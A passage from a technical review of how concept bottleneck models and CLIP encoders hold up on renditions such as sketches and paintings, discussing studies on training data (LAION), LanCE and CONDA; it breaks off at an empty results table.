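Averaging also helped when Wortsman and colleagues had trained the whole network. Averaging two neural networks usually gives a useless one, but it worked here because the trained model had started from the zero-shot model. At α = 0.5, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 89.4% on ImageNet-R and from 86.2% to 86.8% on ImageNet.

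Fitting reduced accuracy more with the smaller ViT-B/16 encoder. The zero-shot classifier got 77.6% of renditions right, the linear probe 70.8% and the fully trained network 65.6%. The probe scored almost 7 points below the zero-shot classifier, compared with less than 4 for the larger encoder. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised the probe to 77.2% and the fully trained network to 78.7%.

A linear concept model could use the same method. If the concepts span the encoder's space, some set of concept weights W₀ reproduces the zero-shot classifier exactly, and averaging W₀ with the fitted weights gives another concept model. But the averaged weights would probably be much less sparse, and therefore harder for a person to read.

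Small training choices can also change robustness without much effect on accuracy on photographs. Wortsman and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. DCBM's lead over DN-CBM on ImageNet-R is also about 8 points. This experiment trained the encoder as well, which neither concept model does, so the effect on them might be smaller. The result is still a reason to vary the training settings before attributing DCBM's lead to its concepts.

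Crabbé and colleagues' results show how much of CLIP's robustness survives fitting. They calculated effective robustness from this trend line:

log-odds under shift = 0.76 × log-odds on ImageNet − 1.49

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet got 70% of ImageNet and 30% of the shifted images right, averaged over the five test sets. This put it exactly on the line, so its effective robustness was zero. The pretrained CLIP encoders started above the line, and training them on ImageNet removed much, but not all, of that advantage. Based on rounded accuracies, the CLIP ResNet-50 was about 20 points above the line zero-shot and about 8 points above it after training. For ViT-L/14, the figure fell from about 38 points to 21.

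### The same text classifier on a different encoder

Arya and colleagues' experiments on B-cos networks come close to testing the encoder separately from the classifier. B-cos networks replace the usual linear steps with ones that make a network's decisions easier to visualise. One of their baselines, Text2Concept, translates another network's vectors into CLIP's space so that CLIP's text vectors can classify them.

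The encoder in this baseline was a B-cos ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Arya and colleagues kept it frozen and trained only a linear layer A on top to mimic CLIP's image vectors. With the same text matrix M₀, the class scores are M₀Aψ(x) for the baseline and M₀φ(x) for CLIP, where ψ(x) and φ(x) are the image vectors from the B-cos network and CLIP.

They also converted CLIP's own ResNet-50 into a B-cos network and trained the whole network to reproduce CLIP's original image vectors. They did this once with ImageNet's images and once with the web images in CC3M. They used the same zero-shot tests for all the models, so differences in scoring cannot explain the results below.

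| Image encoder, all ResNet-50 | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60 | 61 | 35 |
| Text2Concept, ImageNet encoder with a linear layer | 52 | 28 | 15 |
| Converted CLIP, trained on ImageNet images | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| Converted CLIP, trained on CC3M images | 52 | 53 | 29 |

Text2Concept was 8 points worse than the original CLIP on photographs and 33 points worse on renditions. Both used the same text classifier, so the loss comes from the encoder and the translation layer. Because that layer is linear, it can transform or discard parts of the B-cos network's vector, but it can't restore information missing from it. A concept layer on a frozen encoder has the same limitation.

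The converted CLIP trained on CC3M (last row) and Text2Concept both got 52% of ImageNet photographs right, but on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, the converted CLIP got 53% right and Text2Concept got 28%.

The version trained only on ImageNet's images did almost as well on renditions, with 52%, so the web images in CC3M don't seem to have made the difference. This version started from CLIP's weights, was trained to reproduce CLIP's vectors, and kept most of CLIP's ability to recognise renditions. Arya and colleagues trained the whole converted network but only one layer of the Text2Concept model, so the additional training may explain some of the difference between the two.

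### Which properties of an encoder go with robustness

Encoders with the same architecture as CLIP's can differ a good deal in robustness. Crabbé and colleagues compared existing ViT-L/14 encoders trained on four collections of captioned images, all from 2023 or earlier. Used as a zero-shot classifier, the encoder trained on OpenAI's original collection got 75% of ImageNet right and averaged 72% on the five shifted test sets. The one trained on DataComp got 79% and 76%, and the one trained on LAION-2B got 74% and 66%. Switching between encoders with the same architecture could therefore change a concept model's score on renditions by several points.

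Crabbé and colleagues also looked inside the encoders and found that many of the robust ones had a few coordinates far larger than the average, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. None of the non-robust encoders had these outliers, and they disappeared when the researchers trained the robust models further on ImageNet. This correlation does not show that large coordinates cause robustness.

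Crabbé and colleagues then counted how many human-named concepts each encoder's coordinates could detect, using a labelled collection of objects, scenes, materials and textures. They concluded that encoding many concepts was not a sign of robustness to a change of style, which is especially relevant to concept models. The robust zero-shot models did encode many concepts, but so did CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, which classified 25% to 28% of ImageNet correctly and only 9% or 10% of the shifted images. They suggested that the large number of concepts came from training with language.

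In most of the robust zero-shot models, the direction with the greatest influence on the class scores responded best to textures, such as "meshed" and "scaly". After further training on ImageNet, the most influential direction tended to respond to more concrete things, such as a carousel or a pantry. We would not expect texture to be so prominent in the more robust models if robustness to renditions simply meant ignoring texture in favour of shape.

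## Whether renditions are new to the encoder

ImageNet-R is a new domain for DCBM's concepts and classifier weights, which come from ImageNet photographs. It may not be new to DCBM's CLIP encoder, which learned from images on the web, where cartoons, paintings and pictures of toys are common. If the encoder learned there to recognise a drawn zebra, what Prasse and colleagues call a "complete domain shift" is a shift for only part of the model.

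Hendrycks and colleagues had the same doubt about the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, which include a lot of art. That pretraining cut the model's error on renditions by more than half and shrank the gap from 51.3 points to 20.1, far more than any other method they tried. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which mostly excludes art, hardly helped. This suggests that the art in the Instagram images explains the improvement, but the Instagram collection was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, so its size could also explain it.

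### Training data as the source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP's robustness was hard to explain because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching image-caption pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

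To test whether captions add robustness, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these photographs with the text, as in CLIP, and another with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, so the captions added no effective robustness. The best model trained on captions got 31.5% of ImageNet right but only 10.9% of ImageNet-R. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder made the models more accurate but did not increase their effective robustness.

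Fang and colleagues then tried to get CLIP's robustness without its language model. They first trained an encoder on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images. They then trained it further as a classifier, using the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier got 35.7% of ImageNet right and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The classifier's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

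More than a hundred variations in the prompts did not explain the robustness either, nor did other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet. To assess the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. They concluded that the kind of training images was the main cause but did not establish which images mattered.

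Crabbé and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis by Shi and colleagues that measured robustness against accuracy on YFCC-15M as well as on ImageNet. By that measure, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's apparent advantage may therefore come from using ImageNet photographs as the reference data, even though CLIP learned from a much wider range of images.

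### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

An earlier study removed near-duplicates of test images from the LAION collection and found that CLIP still did well on renditions. But removing one cartoon lighthouse leaves thousands of other cartoons for the model to learn from. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) checked the images that remained and found that at least 6.4% were renditions, so they set out to remove whole styles.

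They worked with LAION-200M, a version of the collection without near-duplicates. One annotator sorted 19,000 of its images into three groups, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture were "natural", including high-quality computer renders. Images with flat or simplified texture were renditions. The "ambiguous" group contained mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand or a sculpture with real objects around it, as well as images that were mostly text. Two more annotators later labelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

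Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 13,000 of these labels to train two classifiers, one to detect natural images and one to detect renditions. If the two disagreed about an image, it counted as ambiguous. The researchers ran both classifiers at their default thresholds and at strict ones, chosen so that each classifier was right about 98% of the validation images it accepted. At the strict thresholds, the classifiers found 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions, so the strict figures below are low estimates for LAION.

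| Images | Natural (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Rendition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M, default | 60.7 | 25.4 | 13.9 |
| LAION-200M, strict | 28.4 | 63.7 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet training set, default | 89.2 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet training set, strict | 36.0 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R, default | 9.8 | 25.8 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet-R, strict | 3.6 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| ImageNet-R, 1,000 images labelled by hand | 2.2 | 11.9 | 85.9 |

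LAION-200M contains at least 16 million renditions, more than ten times as many images as the whole ImageNet training set. ImageNet contains a few thousand renditions, but they seem to make no difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on only the natural images in ImageNet, and these networks did about as well on renditions as networks trained on random ImageNet subsets of the same size. For practical purposes, a concept layer trained on ImageNet is therefore trained only on photographs.

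The audit suggests that ImageNet-R contains few natural images. The default classifiers called almost 10% of it natural, but the annotator found only 22 natural images among 1,000 (2.2%), so the classifiers probably mistook some realistic paintings or toys for natural images. The hand labels may undercount natural images, because a rough classifier suggested each label first, and it had been trained to treat everything in ImageNet-R as a rendition. If 2.2% is about right, natural images inflate the scores only slightly. Removing them would lower the 55.4% score of DCBM with Mask R-CNN by only about half a point, assuming the model is as accurate on them as on ImageNet.

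### CLIP trained without renditions

Using the strict thresholds, Mayilvahanan and colleagues extracted 57 million natural images, which they called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models with the small ViT-B/32 encoder from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each: LAION-Natural, two versions of it with 13 or 16 million of the images replaced by renditions, and a random sample of LAION-200M. Keeping the sets the same size removes the main uncertainty in the Instagram result.

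The table gives zero-shot accuracy, averaged over five photographic test sets and seven rendition sets (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from DomainNet). The cleaned versions keep only images that the strict classifiers assigned to the intended group.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) | Photographs, cleaned (%) | Renditions, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
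| With 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| With 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on the cleaned rendition sets as CLIP trained with them, but about as accurate on photographs. Only the model trained without renditions scored much lower on renditions after the test sets were cleaned, so some of its correct answers on the original sets probably came from images that were not clear renditions.

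The drop in accuracy did not shrink with more data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with between 4 and 57 million training images, and on most cleaned rendition sets the natural-only model was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on random LAION images. The natural-only model's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was also much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They expect the same at larger scales, but a trend up to 57 million images doesn't guarantee the same result at the 400 million pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP.

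The natural-only model still got more than one in six clear renditions right, so an encoder can learn something about drawings from photographs alone. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to fixed sets of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs. The best mixture for accuracy on both kinds of image is unclear, because the paper gives the ratio of renditions to photographs as 1:3 to 1:1 in one place and 1:1 to 3:1 in another.

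The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the model trained on LAION-Natural went without most partly stylised images as well as clear renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that such ambiguous images helped the random LAION set, which did about as well as the mixture with 13 million renditions despite containing only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million. Second, they did not match the objects shown in the renditions and the photographs. If zebras are more common among LAION's renditions than among its photographs, adding renditions also adds images of zebras.

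### Seeing other styles

An encoder may have seen many paintings and cartoons but little embroidery, so exposure to renditions is a matter of degree. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) controlled which styles and classes a CLIP model saw. The study combined captioned ImageNet photographs with images from DomainNet and tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes, which all the models had seen in photographs.

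| Training images added to the photographs | Sketches correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles closed a little over two fifths of the gap between a model trained only on photographs and one whose training included sketches of the tested classes. This is consistent with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' view that exposure matters, but it also shows some transfer to a style absent from the model's training data.

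Training on sketches of other classes helped a model recognize sketches of a class only if those other classes were not among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model trained on sketched cats but no sketched dogs may learn that a sketch is never a dog. Transfer failed almost completely for the doodles in DomainNet's "quickdraw" set, where one model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had been trained on as doodles and 1.7% of those from the other classes.

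Kempf and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplies DN-CBM's concepts, to compare the encoders' most important features for a given class across styles. Training on more styles raised the overlap between these features by 7.1 points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. Concept scores may therefore carry over to drawings better when the encoder is trained on many styles, although these features had no human-checked names and the experiment did not include a concept bottleneck.

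However, having seen similar pictures may not be enough for an encoder to classify an image correctly. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, trained CLIP models further on some domains and tested them on others. They searched LAION-400M for the closest match to each test image, but the closeness of that match predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how close CLIP had placed the image to the text of its correct label before the further training. Accuracy was almost zero for the images farthest from their labels and almost perfect for the closest.

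This is not very surprising, since zero-shot classification uses the same similarity to choose its answer. But it suggests that exposure to renditions may not be enough. An encoder trained on many images of plush pandas could still do poorly on them if the captions never mentioned a panda. Teterwak and colleagues also found that every training method they tested did poorly on images that CLIP had matched badly with their labels. If the same holds for a concept layer trained on ImageNet, the layer will mostly recognise renditions that the encoder had already learned to connect with the right name.

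### A shift for the concept layer or the whole system

DCBM's concepts and weights were derived without renditions, but its encoder, CLIP, was probably trained on some. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so outside researchers can't count the renditions in it, but the contents of LAION suggest there were many.

The concept layer receives only the encoder's vector, not the drawing itself. If CLIP's pretraining taught the encoder to give drawn and photographed zebras nearly the same vector, then the added style vector s is small and the concept layer's input shifts little, however different the two pictures look. A concept model can therefore classify a drawing correctly because the encoder has already removed most of the difference, or because the concept scores remain accurate despite a large difference in the vectors. Only the second explanation would support the argument that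 concepts make a classifier robust.

DN-CBM's concepts come from CC3M's web images, which may also include renditions. DCBM and DN-CBM use the same encoder, so a difference in encoder training cannot explain DCBM's lead. But neither score measures how well a concept model would do if every part of it had been trained only on photographs.

### A concept model on a photograph-only encoder

The models from Mayilvahanan and colleagues would allow a direct test. One encoder was trained on LAION-Natural and another with 13 million renditions, and the two are about equally accurate on photographs. A researcher could freeze both encoders, train a concept model and a linear probe on each with the natural images in ImageNet, and test all four classifiers on the cleaned ImageNet-R, which has 15,847 images and still covers all 200 classes. Restricted scoring would give all four the same possible answers.

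These invented accuracies on renditions show how to read the result.

| Encoder's training images | Linear probe (%) | Concept model (%) | Benefit of concepts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Photographs and renditions | 45 | 46 | 1 |

Here the concept layer helps when renditions are new to the whole system, but it helps very little when the encoder has seen them in pretraining. If the concept model also scored 20% in the first row, the concepts would add nothing under a complete shift, and accuracy on renditions would depend on the encoder. If the benefit were 6 points in both rows, the concepts would help whether or not the encoder had seen renditions.

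The concepts would also have to come from photographs. They could be crops from ImageNet, as in DCBM, but an autoencoder trained on CC3M would reintroduce renditions. Written concepts would complicate the comparison because the two text encoders learned from different captions. The list would also have to be shorter than ViT-B/32's 512 coordinates, or a linear concept model could copy the probe. A list of 100 or 200 concepts would make a clearer test, and a random list of the same length would show whether any benefit came from the concepts or just from having fewer dimensions.

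The Text2Concept baseline is fairly close to the first row, since its encoder learned from ImageNet, but it has no concept layer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said they would release their trained models, so the researcher would not have to repeat the step that takes the most compute. Training their 28 or so CLIP models took about 8,000 GPU hours. A concept layer on a frozen encoder needs so little compute that the researcher could train it several times to check whether a difference of a few points is more than chance.

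## Two methods for keeping concept models accurate under shift

In a concept model with a frozen encoder, the concept vectors and the weights from concepts to classes can still change. Two methods from 2025 adjust one or both to keep the model accurate when the images change. LanCE (Language-guided Concept-Erasing) adjusts the weights during training, using written descriptions of styles, such as "a sketch" or "a sculpture", but no images in those styles. CONDA (concept-based dynamic adaptation) adjusts both the vectors and the weights after deployment, using unlabelled images from the new setting.

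Researchers call LanCE's task domain generalisation and CONDA's task test-time adaptation. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, describe generalisation as the stricter of the two, because the model sees nothing of the new environment beforehand. The difference affects how to interpret a score on renditions. A model that adapts to ImageNet-R has trained on the test pictures, though not on their labels, while DCBM's concept layer had never seen ImageNet-R when Prasse and colleagues tested it.

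### Turning a style into a vector

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) introduce LanCE in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* with the example of an apple. A concept model trained on photographs might rely on red colour, a waxy surface and a round shape, but a pencil sketch keeps only the shape. They found that CLIP's scores for "red color" changed more between photographs and sketches than its scores for "round shape".

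LanCE estimates how a style changes every concept score and trains the classifier to ignore that change. This avoids the slow work of deleting style-dependent concepts by hand. The estimate uses CLIP's text encoder. Subtracting the vector for "A photo of an apple" from the vector for "A sketch of an apple" should cancel the apple and leave the change of style. Concepts whose vectors align with this difference, such as "shiny, waxy surface texture", depend on style more than concepts such as "leaf around the stem".

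This works only if the difference between two texts resembles the difference between real pictures. To check, Zeng and colleagues averaged CLIP's image vectors for each class in two styles, subtracted one average from the other, and had a captioning program describe the result. For sketches and sculptures, the captions were mostly style words such as "sketch" and "sculpture", along with background words such as "white". The image difference therefore seems to include background as well as style.

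Lyou and colleagues report a result that fits poorly with this. They wrote detailed captions, including descriptions of style, for photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from the PACS dataset. CLIP's image vectors contained a good deal of information about style, but its text vectors for the captions contained almost none. Both findings could be true, since subtracting two texts about the same class might isolate a style signal that is otherwise too weak to matter. But if that signal points in a different direction from the style change in real images, LanCE will train the classifier to ignore the wrong direction.

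### The loss

Let T(p, y) be the text vector for class y in style p, C the matrix of concept vectors, and W the weights from concepts to classes. LanCE computes

Δt(p, y) = T(p, y) − T(photo, y)

â(p, y) = C Δt(p, y)

Here â(p, y) is the predicted change in the concept scores when a photograph of class y becomes a picture in style p. Multiplying it by W gives the predicted change in the class scores. The extra loss is the average size of that change over all styles and classes:

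L_style = average of |W â(p, y)|

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy plus λL_style, and Zeng and colleagues set λ to 1. L_style is zero when no listed style changes any class score. It is computed from text vectors alone, so it needs no additional images.

In an invented example, sketching an apple lowers "red" by 0.5 and "round" by 0.05. With weights of 2 and 1 on these concepts, the score for "apple" falls by 1.05. With weights of 1 and 2, it falls by only 0.6, so the loss is lower with those weights as long as they still classify the photographs well.

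For a linear concept model, WC is the single matrix M that acts on the encoder's vector, and W â(p, y) equals MΔt(p, y). LanCE therefore penalises M's response to an estimated style vector. The same penalty would work on an ordinary linear probe, which has an M but no concepts. Zeng and colleagues do not report that experiment, so we cannot tell from their results whether LanCE's gains depend on concepts.

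The loss is also stricter than it needs to be. A style changes the model's answer only if it changes the difference between two class scores, but LanCE penalises any change in any score. In the earlier zebra example, embroidery raised the scores for "zebra" and "horse" by 1.68 each and did not change the answer, while the pencil sketch changed them by −0.80 and 0.30 and produced the wrong answer. Averaged over the two classes, the penalty for embroidery would be about three times as large as for the sketch.

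### Paintings, clip art, sculptures and 3D models

Zeng and colleagues tested LanCE on four collections that pair photographs with one other style:

- CUB-Painting has photographs and paintings of the bird species in CUB.
- AwA2-clipart has 37,328 photographs and 5,319 clip art images of 50 kinds of animal.
- LADA-Sculpture has 13,240 photographs and 2,162 pictures of sculptures, also of 50 kinds of animal.
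- LADV-3D has 17,080 photographs and 3,587 computer-rendered models of 50 kinds of vehicle.

They built the last three themselves by collecting pictures from the web and filtering them by hand. These sets avoid two problems of ImageNet-R. The photographs and renditions cover the same classes, so a model does not have to choose among hundreds of classes that never appear. Each set also has only one new style, so a low score on sculptures cannot be due to other styles, such as tattoos.

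They added LanCE to three concept models. CLIP-CBM uses attributes written by people, the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues takes its concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, and LaBo, from *Language in a Bottle*, uses concepts written by a language model. All three used the ViT-L/14 encoder and trained only on photographs. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on photographs, then on the other style.

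| Classifier | Birds, paintings | Animals, clip art | Animals, sculptures | Vehicles, 3D models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.2 / 52.8 | 95.7 / 90.3 | 91.3 / 82.1 | 71.8 / 66.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.0 / 61.4 | 97.1 / 86.8 | 96.8 / 74.4 | 93.7 / 63.8 |
| CLIP-CBM | 78.5 / 50.5 | 95.7 / 81.9 | 96.7 / 70.4 | 92.2 / 60.6 |
| CLIP-CBM with LanCE | 78.7 / 55.5 | 95.7 / 83.7 | 96.8 / 75.8 | 92.6 / 63.5 |
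| Post-hoc CBM | 75.9 / 54.4 | 97.2 / 84.8 | 97.6 / 76.7 | 94.7 / 65.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM with LanCE | 76.5 / 57.5 | 97.2 / 86.6 | 97.6 / 79.7 | 94.8 / 68.3 |
| LaBo | 81.9 / 56.2 | 97.1 / 84.2 | 97.4 / 74.6 | 99.9 / 63.2 |
| LaBo with LanCE | 82.3 / 59.6 | 97.3 / 87.7 | 98.1 / 80.0 | 99.9 / 68.0 |

LanCE raised accuracy on the new style in all twelve comparisons, by 1.8 to 5.4 points and by 3.5 on average. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, but gains in all twelve comparisons would be unlikely to occur by chance. With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, LanCE raised accuracy in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but lowered it by 2.7 points for the post-hoc CBM on clip art.

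The rows without LanCE include the linear probe that Prasse and colleagues left out of their comparison on ImageNet-R. On the new styles, the unmodified concept models did worse than the probe in nine of twelve cases. LaBo offers the fairest comparison because it matched the probe to within a point on photographs of birds and animals. It scored 5.2 points lower than the probe on paintings, 2.6 points lower on clip art, and about the same on sculptures. Lower accuracy on photographs cannot explain these losses. On these test sets, concepts alone gave no general protection against a change of style.

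With LanCE, the concept models beat the probe in six of twelve cases, so the method roughly closes the gap. Zero-shot classification still beat every concept model on clip art and sculptures, just as it beat the probe on ImageNet-R. On paintings of birds it did worse than all the concept models with LanCE, probably because CLIP is not very good at matching the names of 200 bird species to pictures; it got only 62.2% of the bird photographs right.

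The table's results for vehicle photographs look odd, because LaBo got 99.9% right and a linear probe on the same encoder got only 93.7%. Either the probe needed more training or something inflated LaBo's score, so the comparison between them is less reliable for vehicles.

Zeng and colleagues also trained LaBo on DomainNet's photographs and tested it on the other five styles. Adding LanCE raised accuracy from 48.4% to 53.0% on infographics, from 66.2% to 68.9% on paintings, from 66.4% to 69.0% on sketches and from 76.0% to 77.4% on clip art. On quick doodles, where LaBo alone got only 16.6% right, LanCE added 0.7 points. These scores average 54.7% without LanCE and 57.1% with it, a gain of 2.4 points. The published averages, 55.6% and 56.2%, do not match the scores for the separate styles and make the gain look smaller.

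Telling the language model to list only concepts that still apply when the style changes worked less well. Zeng and colleagues found that it helped in some cases, such as training on the photographs or sketches in PACS, but not consistently. They point out that even a concept shared by two styles can look different in each, as a deer's antlers do in a photograph and a cartoon. The argument for robustness depends on the concept scorer recognising the antlers despite this difference.

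### What LanCE has to know about the target style

LanCE needs only the name of a new style, not pictures in it. Zeng and colleagues got 200 style names from GPT-3.5 and used the same list for every test. The names range from "oil painting" and "woodcut" to "tarot card", "Moai statue" and "lava lamp pattern".

The list includes the styles used in the tests. It opens with "painting, clipart, infographic, quickdraw, sketch", which are DomainNet's five styles other than photographs. "Quickdraw" is the name of a collection of doodles, and a language model is unlikely to produce it unprompted, so whoever made the list probably had DomainNet in mind. The tests therefore show how LanCE performs when someone has guessed the style correctly.

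To see what happens otherwise, Zeng and colleagues removed the names related to each test style and trained LaBo again.

| LaBo's accuracy on the new style (%) | Paintings | Clip art | Sculptures | 3D models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without LanCE | 56.2 | 84.2 | 74.6 | 63.2 |
| With unrelated styles only | 57.6 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 65.5 |
| With all 200 styles | 59.6 | 87.7 | 80.0 | 68.0 |

The unrelated names produced a little under half of the gain on average. Their true share may be smaller, because the keyword filter missed some related names. For the sculpture test, it removed names containing "sculpture", "statue" or "3D" but kept "stone carving" and "totem pole". On DomainNet's doodles, the unrelated names lowered accuracy slightly, from 16.6% to 16.3%.

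Accuracy on new styles rose quickly with the first 20 or so names, then more slowly, and Zeng and colleagues consider 100 enough. LanCE relies on CLIP representing the names well, and they warn that this may fail in specialised fields such as medicine.

A small human evaluation suggests that the penalty changes which concepts the classifier uses. Three experts rated the ten concepts with the largest weights for each class in DomainNet. They judged 64% of LaBo's top concepts to be stable across styles, and 82% after training with LanCE. The share they judged useful for identifying the class rose from 75% to 79%. The evaluation did not test whether CLIP scores these concepts correctly on a drawing.

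Like LanCE, *TIDE* (2025) aims to improve generalisation through concepts. It trains a classifier to attend to local parts, such as a bird's beak and eyes, and to give each part similar internal features across styles. It finds these parts with attention maps from an image-generating model, so unlike LanCE, it ties each concept to a place in the picture.

### CONDA's definitions

*CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their paper on adaptive concept bottlenecks, formally defines the low-level and concept-level shifts described earlier. P_con is the distribution of concept scores on the source (the training images) or the target (the new images), and P_pred is the distribution of the classifier's predictions.

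- In a low-level shift, such as blur, P_con is the same for the source and the target, and so is P_pred.
- In a concept-level shift, P_con changes but P_pred should not. Their example is a waterbird that now appears over land. The score for "water" falls, but the bird is still a waterbird.
- A concept set is complete if some classifier on its scores gives the same P_pred for source and target under both kinds of shift.

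The definition of completeness is too weak if taken literally. A classifier that always predicts "landbird" gives the same distribution of predictions in every domain, so every concept set would count as complete. Choi and colleagues clearly mean that the classifier must also be accurate, since they describe a mapping from concept scores to labels that covers both domains. With that requirement, a concept set is complete if its scores contain enough information to identify the class in both the source and target domains.

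The definitions imply three possible failures. The concept scores may change under a shift that should not affect them. The scores may change as they should, but the classifier may depend on the ones that changed. Or the concept list may omit something the classifier needs in the target domain, in which case no classifier using only those scores could be accurate there.

### A line drawing of a tiger

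In an invented example, a concept model has only two concepts, "stripes" and "orange". Photographs of tigers score 0.9 on "stripes" and 0.8 on "orange", while photographs of zebras score 0.9 and 0, so the two concepts are enough to tell the animals apart in photographs. A line drawing of a tiger, however, shows the stripes but not the orange.

The correct scores for the drawing are 0.9 for stripes and 0 for orange. This is a concept-level shift because the distribution of correct scores has changed. The drawn tiger now has exactly the same scores as a zebra, so no choice of weights can separate them. The concept list that was complete for photographs is incomplete for line drawings.

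Adding "whiskers" would fix the concept list, but the model might still misclassify the tiger. Orange was enough to identify a tiger in the photographs, so training may have put nearly all the weight on orange. The model would then still answer "zebra", even though its concept scores were all correct and contained enough information to identify the tiger.

A scorer that had learned the texture of striped fur might also miss the stripes, even though they are plainly visible in the drawing. For this concept, the shift is low-level. One drawing can therefore cause all three failures, and whether a rendition counts as a low-level or a concept-level shift depends on the concept list. If the list contains only shapes and patterns, a change from photographs to line drawings can be entirely low-level.

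### Updating the model from unlabelled images

CONDA has an update for each failure. All of the updates need labels, but the new images are unlabeled, so CONDA generates pseudo-labels. It runs zero-shot classification and a linear probe on each image, using the same frozen encoder, and takes the more confident prediction as the pseudo-label. Choi and colleagues avoid using the concept model's own predictions because that model has become unreliable.

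The first update moves the concept vectors so that the scores on new images look like the scores on the old ones. It does not need the original photographs, but it needs a summary of them, namely the mean μ_y and covariance matrix Σ_y of the concept scores for each class. With v = Cφ(x) as the concept scores of a new image, its distance from class y is

D(x, y) = (v − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (v − μ_y)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if the class rarely varies in that direction. CONDA minimises

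log(D_own / D_other) + λ‖C − C_source‖²

averaged over the batch. D_own is the distance from the class in the pseudo-label, and D_other is the average distance from all the other classes. The second term keeps the concept vectors close to where they started.

This update could do harm on the tiger drawing. Photographs of tigers have a high average score for "orange", so minimising the distance pushes the "orange" vector towards one that also gives line drawings of tigers a high score. The model might then classify the drawing as a tiger again, but its explanation would include a colour the drawing doesn't have.

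Next, CONDA holds the concept vectors fixed and retrains the weights W on the pseudo-labels, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero. This could move weight from "orange" to "whiskers". Finally it adds a few new concept vectors C̃, usually five, with their own weights W̃, so the class scores become

(WC + W̃C̃)φ(x) + b + b̃

where b and b̃ are constants added to each class score. Training the new vectors penalises them for resembling the old ones or each other, and rewards them for scoring high on their nearest images, which should make them easier to name. These extra concepts are the remedy for an incomplete list.

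CONDA works through the new images in batches. For each batch, it takes 20 small steps per update (50 on one dataset), then predicts the classes of the same images and carries the updated model over to the next batch. The updates take well under a second.

The updated model is still a single linear classifier on the encoder's vector. CONDA trains it to agree with two other linear classifiers on that vector, the zero-shot classifier and the probe, so we expect its accuracy to be close to theirs.

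### Results on five datasets

Choi and colleagues tested three concept models. The first is the post-hoc CBM with a general bank of concepts. The second learns its concept vectors by optimising accuracy, so a person may not be able to name them. The third takes its concepts from GPT-3. The shifts were mild corruption of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, swapped backgrounds in Waterbirds, cats and dogs in front of shelves instead of other furniture in Metashift, and tissue slides from a different hospital in Camelyon17. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted images, averaged over the classes, before and after adaptation.

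| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | CBM with learned concepts | CBM with GPT-3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
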